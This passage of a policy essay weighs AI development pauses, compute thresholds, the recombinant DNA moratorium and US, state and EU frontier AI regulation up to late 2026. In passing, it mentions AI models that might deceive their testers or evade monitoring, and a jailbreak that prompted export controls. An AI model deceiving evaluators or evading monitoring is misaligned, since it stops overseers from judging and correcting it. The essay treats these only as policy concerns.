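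The same thing happens after a complete stop. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) assumes that compute doubles every six months and that a laboratory must quadruple its research compute to double its speed. Under those assumptions, a laboratory that pauses for the first six months of an 18-month development period finishes only about 2.4 months late, because it resumes with twice as much compute. A government could preserve more of the delay by limiting how much compute companies may use for capability research after the pause. In Gan's model, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, which leaves the rest for safety research.

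Stockpiled chips also make a long international pause harder to maintain, because a country that broke the agreement could move faster. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the time a follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to less than six after two years.

Unlike a temporary halt, a permanent limit keeps adding delay. With compute fixed and efficiency improving sixfold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year instead of 27-fold. Each year under the limit therefore adds about 5.5 months of delay, or about 16 months over three years. Of the three proposals, a lasting limit could have slowed the frontier the most, provided it applied to the models companies were building.

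### What became of 10^26 operations

Biden's reporting duty set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and a licence or a legal limit could easily have used the same number. Such a rule might have missed important models. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than this (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish made the same disclosure and said that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The two had led the 2020 research on scaling laws that helped persuade officials to watch compute.

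Outsiders had expected larger numbers. Days earlier, David Sacks, the former White House adviser, had associated leading models with roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A regulator that relied on public estimates could have wrongly thought a model was covered.

The disclosure also affects the delay calculation. If its training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, a company that used 10^25 operations in early 2023 would have used about 9 × 10^26 three years later. Most of Anthropic's models used far less than that, so its progress must have depended more on algorithms than the example assumes. If its training compute had doubled each year instead, a six-month halt to compute growth would have delayed its progress by about 1.7 months rather than 2.7.

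Still, the threshold may have covered the models that worried officials most. In a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's statement about "most" of its Claude models leaves room for its largest, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOPs, though this is only a guess. But McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

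Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect his own company more than most because he thinks it trains models more efficiently. Sacks objected that it could impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, this tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress (ln 10 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years).

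Other measures have their own problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, the model's prediction error before reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Kaplan prefers a combination of capability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. However, because a regulator can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, a training licence would still have needed something like compute to decide who must apply, and a power to cover other developers whose earlier models had shown dangerous abilities.

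### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Supporters of a pause often cite an earlier one in biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Their worries included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and inserting DNA from viruses that cause cancer in animals. Scientists almost everywhere appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them later, as evidence suggested that the dangers were smaller than feared.

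The moratorium lasted about seven months, close to the length the AI letter's signatories wanted, and it shows that scientists can agree to stop. But Berg and his colleagues worked in the field and could describe the experiments they wanted postponed, whereas in 2023 nobody could say in advance which training run would produce a dangerous ability. Biologists also had precautions to develop, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. AI researchers had no agreed equivalent for a model that might deceive its testers.

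The biologists were also funded differently from the AI companies. Most of them depended on public grants, so the government could make its guidelines a condition of funding. The biotechnology industry hardly existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, was founded only in 1976. OpenAI and Google had private money, paying customers and competitors, and could refuse federal funds.

The Future of Life Institute's letter listed gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, among the technologies that society had paused. The US government stopped new funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014 and lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause lasted much longer than the 1974 moratorium, but it too applied only to public funding and did not bind privately funded laboratories. A similar halt to public funding for AI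 in 2023 would have missed nearly all the important developers.

### What the time could have bought

A delay is useful only if somebody uses the time. In March 2023 OpenAI said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer, and that the model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for prohibited content. OpenAI did this work after training GPT-4. Six months of work can therefore improve a model that has already been trained, but companies did not need an industry-wide pause to do it.

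A six-month pause would have had a much less certain effect on the harder problem of keeping future systems under control. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan treats the rate at which safety research reduces risk as unknown, and notes that nobody has measured it. In one invented scenario, a laboratory that puts all its compute into safety research takes 2.9 months to halve the monthly risk of catastrophe from a given model. Six months would cut the risk to about a quarter of its starting level. If the research were half as productive, six months would cut the risk only to about half its starting level. A pause in which companies did no safety research would add nothing to their knowledge.

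The value of a pause also depends on when it happens. Gan cites an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that modern models make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If so, a month of delay is more useful in 2026 than in 2023, when researchers had weaker tools and could not yet study models with the most dangerous abilities. This is a good argument against using up political support on an early pause, though it is weaker if researchers needed the earlier months to prepare.

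Anthropic has since postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay of at least six weeks would give the company time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its goals match its developers' intentions. He called six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that a leading company can postpone a training run without a law requiring it, but its results are not yet known.

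Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants laws to slow development down instead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a six-month pause in 2023 would have made little difference to that risk, though a few months could have been useful if the main need was better security or testing for the next model.

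Extra time could have helped governments too, but a six-month pause starting in April 2023 would have come too early for most of them. It would have ended in October, before the Bletchley summit and before either the British or the American AI Safety Institute existed. Officials could have hired faster with or without a pause.

A licence would probably have done more to build state capacity than a pause, even if it had slowed development less. An agency deciding each application would have needed permanent staff, access to models and a budget to test them. Its first decisions might have changed little about GPT-4's immediate successors, but its inspectors would have had time to learn on models that were not yet very dangerous.

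## Whether early action helped or hindered later regulation

Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and people have drawn opposite lessons from what followed. Some think the measures of 2023 gave later governments staff, definitions and working relationships with AI companies. Others think the measures provoked organised opposition and used up the political opportunity that ChatGPT's release had created. These views can both be partly true.

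### Process tracing

Economists could measure the effect of Italy's ChatGPT suspension by comparing Italy with France, where the service stayed available. No such comparison exists for the effect of Biden's executive order on later regulation, so historians and political scientists use process tracing for this kind of question. They work out which documents and which sequence of decisions they would expect to find if a causal claim were true, then look for them.

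If Biden's order shaped a later law, the law must have come after the order and its drafters must have known about it. The claim is false if either condition fails, but meeting both proves little, because many unrelated things also came later. A clause copied from the order is much better evidence, since it would probably not exist if the order had no influence. The rival claim, that the order provoked opposition, can be tested by checking whether opponents named the order as a grievance before they acted.

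### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

Biden's executive order on AI helped to provoke its own repeal. Trump campaigned on a promise to "repeal Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Republicans and many in industry regarded Biden's use of the Defense Production Act as an overreach, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*.

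Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, in a document that revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order might well have been revoked even if nobody had objected to what it said. Its form mattered at least as much as its content, because a president can cancel a predecessor's order with a signature.

The revocation ended the only binding federal duty on frontier developers. The AI specialists hired under Biden later left in large numbers, so the claim that 2023 built lasting expertise is weak for most of the US government. Older agencies shrank too. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

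### The institute that survived

The US AI Safety Institute is the best American example of an early measure that lasted, since its testing agreements survived its renaming as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for the government to lead in evaluating the national security risks of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that this continued earlier American policy. The administration had thus decided to keep testing models well before Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026.

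Mythos then made the work more urgent. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. These agreements came the month after Mythos, whereas the first two had come 13 months after the White House pledge of 2023. Alarm probably explains much of the difference in speed, but officials also had an office already in place and could copy the earlier agreements.

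CAISI remained small. Axios reported that its budget was $15 million and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the Action Plan.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of at least $100 million, as well as some modified versions of those models. Developers would have needed to be able to shut a model down completely, and owners of large computing clusters would have had to check who was training models on them. CSIS cites experts who thought even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

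Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also commissioned a group of experts to write *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report took "trust but verify" as its guiding principle and recommended more transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

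Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then sponsored SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its duties on computing clusters. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, that December. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators had moved from liability towards transparency partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

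California passed SB 53 a year after SB 1047 failed, which suggests that the failed bill did not use up the political opportunity for a frontier AI law. It may even have made SB 53 look moderate, though no document establishes this. But a modest bill might have passed in 2024, in which case SB 1047 set its supporters back a year.

Both state laws kept the threshold of 10^26 operations, and CSIS calls the threshold in Biden's order the reference point for most of the state bills. The match is fairly good evidence that the order influenced the laws. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that California's legislators took the number from the order. If they did, they would almost certainly have written 10^26. If they chose independently, they might have had a one-in-five chance of picking it over 10^25, 10^27 or a different measure. Finding 10^26 in the bill moves the odds from 1:1 to 5:1,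 or a probability of about 83%.

The calculation can't rule out a common source, such as researchers who advised both the White House and the states. CSIS thinks frontier rules in different places became similar because the same experts, companies and campaign groups worked on them from autumn 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, supported SB 1047 and then led the EU working group on technical safety measures for its code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped write both the California report and the EU code. Some of these ideas would probably have spread even if Biden had not signed his executive order.

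The inherited threshold of 10^26 operations also had defects. In May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above it: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes from those figures that the Californian and New York laws would cover xAI and OpenAI but miss Anthropic and Google. The estimates may be wrong, since Kaplan's disclosure did not rule out that Anthropic's largest models exceed the threshold. A lower threshold has the opposite problem of covering too many models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

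Biden's order required companies to report their own tests, so it was not the source of later proposals for compulsory outside audits. Legislators put audits into versions of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act and later took them out. According to *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026), Illinois kept them in the law it passed in 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed.

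### The fight over state laws

The state laws provoked opposition in Washington. In 2025 Republicans tried to put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The unfinished state AI regulation debate* recounts that Senator Ted Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, who then withdrew her support, and that the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Another attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn.

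Trump then signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' federal funding. Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, notes that Trump signed it after it was clear that SB 53 and the RAISE Act would become law. This sequence fits the claim that regulation provokes a backlash, but opponents objected mostly to laws from 2025. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills on many subjects, so opponents would have had reason to seek a federal ban on state AI laws even without the White House pledge or the Bletchley summit.

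By mid-2026, some supporters of a single national law had proposed building it from state laws. Khan's (2026) *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* explains that OpenAI published a plan in June for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would adopt recent and pending state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would require outside audits of frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft as an attempt to address frontier safety and the limits on state power together.

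Leicht, who had argued that safety advocates wasted the window after ChatGPT, now expected another to open soon after the November 2026 midterm elections. He thought it would close once candidates began campaigning for the 2028 presidential nominations. His forecast suggests that governments can draw on public attention more than once, because new products and new dangers keep renewing it. But a coalition that has already defeated one bill may be quicker to oppose the next.

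### What Europe postponed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, would move from August 2027 to August 2028. Negotiators agreed on a revision in May 2026.

Most of the rules added during the 2023 rush to regulate generative AI were not delayed, which suggests that the rush did not cause the delay to the high-risk rules. The high-risk rules came from the 2021 draft and were postponed partly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed. The duties for general-purpose models, which negotiators settled in December 2023, had already taken effect on schedule in August 2025. The main delay to the 2023 additions was extra time for existing products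 to start marking AI-generated output.

The newer chapter may have survived partly because it left room for changes. It broadly defines the duties of developers of the most capable models and leaves the details to the code of practice. The EU's AI Office can also apply these duties to a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. CSIS thinks Biden's order served as a benchmark for the negotiators, who were working on this chapter at about the same time. They may have borrowed the idea of a compute threshold, but they set theirs a tenth as high.

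### The order of June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, later said the administration was considering an order to ensure that future models with serious security implications were "proven safe" before release. According to CSIS, the White House had not previously explored such a review in Trump's second term.

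Trump first turned down a draft that gave the government 90 days to examine a model, then on 2 June signed a version that gave it 30. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the signed text nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The sequence points clearly to Mythos as the trigger. Comparing the text with Biden's order helps show what officials inherited. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the details of the newer order.

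| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10^26 operations, until officials set other criteria | Those that pass a set level in a classified test of cyber ability |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What developers do | Must report training plans, security measures and test results | May give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners |
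| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |

The 2023 order and the newer one have little in common. The newer order gives the head of the federal standards agency that houses CAISI only a consulting role, and it mentions Biden's policies only as "bureaucratic constraints" that Trump had removed. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a test of dangerous ability is a sturdier basis for reviewing models than the 2023 order provided. That is a fair point about reviewing models at release, but it doesn't apply during training, when there is no model to test.

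There was more continuity in practice. The new order called for a "voluntary framework" for reviews, which officials finished by 1 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way, which had grown out of the institute founded in 2023.

The framework is secret, which makes further checking hard. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on it, who say it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either, and leaves out open models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House still had not published it. In November the administration refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, despite a September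 agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) points out that outsiders can't tell whether a company in the scheme may share its models with foreign governments.

It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme is. Although the order rules out compulsory licensing, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic's models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the United States now had an involuntary system of approval before release.

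### Whether a law in 2023 would have prevented this

Some critics think Congress could have avoided the improvisation by passing a law three years earlier. Axios reports that the export controls followed a warning from Amazon about a jailbreak, and that the government and the companies had no agreed way to judge when a jailbreak was serious enough for officials to step in. A source familiar with the events told Axios that a shared severity scale might have prevented the controls. Biden's order had required companies to report whether testers could get around their models' safeguards, but Trump dropped the requirement. Asad Ramzanali, a former Biden technology official, thought the government was right to set rules for powerful models now, but said that "we should never have been here". Some people in the industry wished for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies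 Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

The argument relies heavily on one anonymous source. Biden's reporting duty might not have produced the warning, since it covered a developer's own test results and Amazon reported this jailbreak. A statute could have helped more by giving officials a procedure that included milder steps than cutting off every foreign user. The Center for American Progress now wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to public disclosure and court review.

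Trump would have needed Congress to repeal a statute, whereas he could revoke the order himself. Repeal would normally have needed 60 votes in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, and the 99–1 vote suggests that few senators wanted to be seen removing AI rules without replacing them. Neglect was a more realistic danger, because an administration can leave an agency without money or staff. Congress can also cancel recently finished regulations by a simple majority, so if an agency had taken until late 2024 to write the detailed rules, the new Congress could have struck them down within months.

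Another reply is that a 2023 law would have targeted the wrong thing. Beier and MacCarthy call the compute thresholds of that period arbitrary because they measured computing power instead of risk, and a statute fixed at 10^26 operations might have missed some leading models of 2026. But a 2023 law could still have covered the danger by using the definition in Biden's order, which identified models of concern partly by their potential for "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation", a good description of what Mythos could do. A law with that definition and a power to update the threshold would have aged much better than one with a fixed number.

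The critics' hardest problem is that a new law would have left the executive's existing powers in place. Beier and MacCarthy argue that a federal AI law would achieve little while the executive can still restrict models through export controls, so Congress would have to limit that authority too. Hardly anyone was asking Congress to do so in 2023.

Whether a statute would have changed the decision also depends on why officials acted. If they feared the jailbreak and lacked a better tool, it might well have. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests another motive, because the administration had been fighting Anthropic for months over the company's limits on military use of its models. According to the Brennan Center, allies of the administration deny that the dispute played a part. If it did, officials could have bypassed the statute's procedure and sent the same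 export letter.
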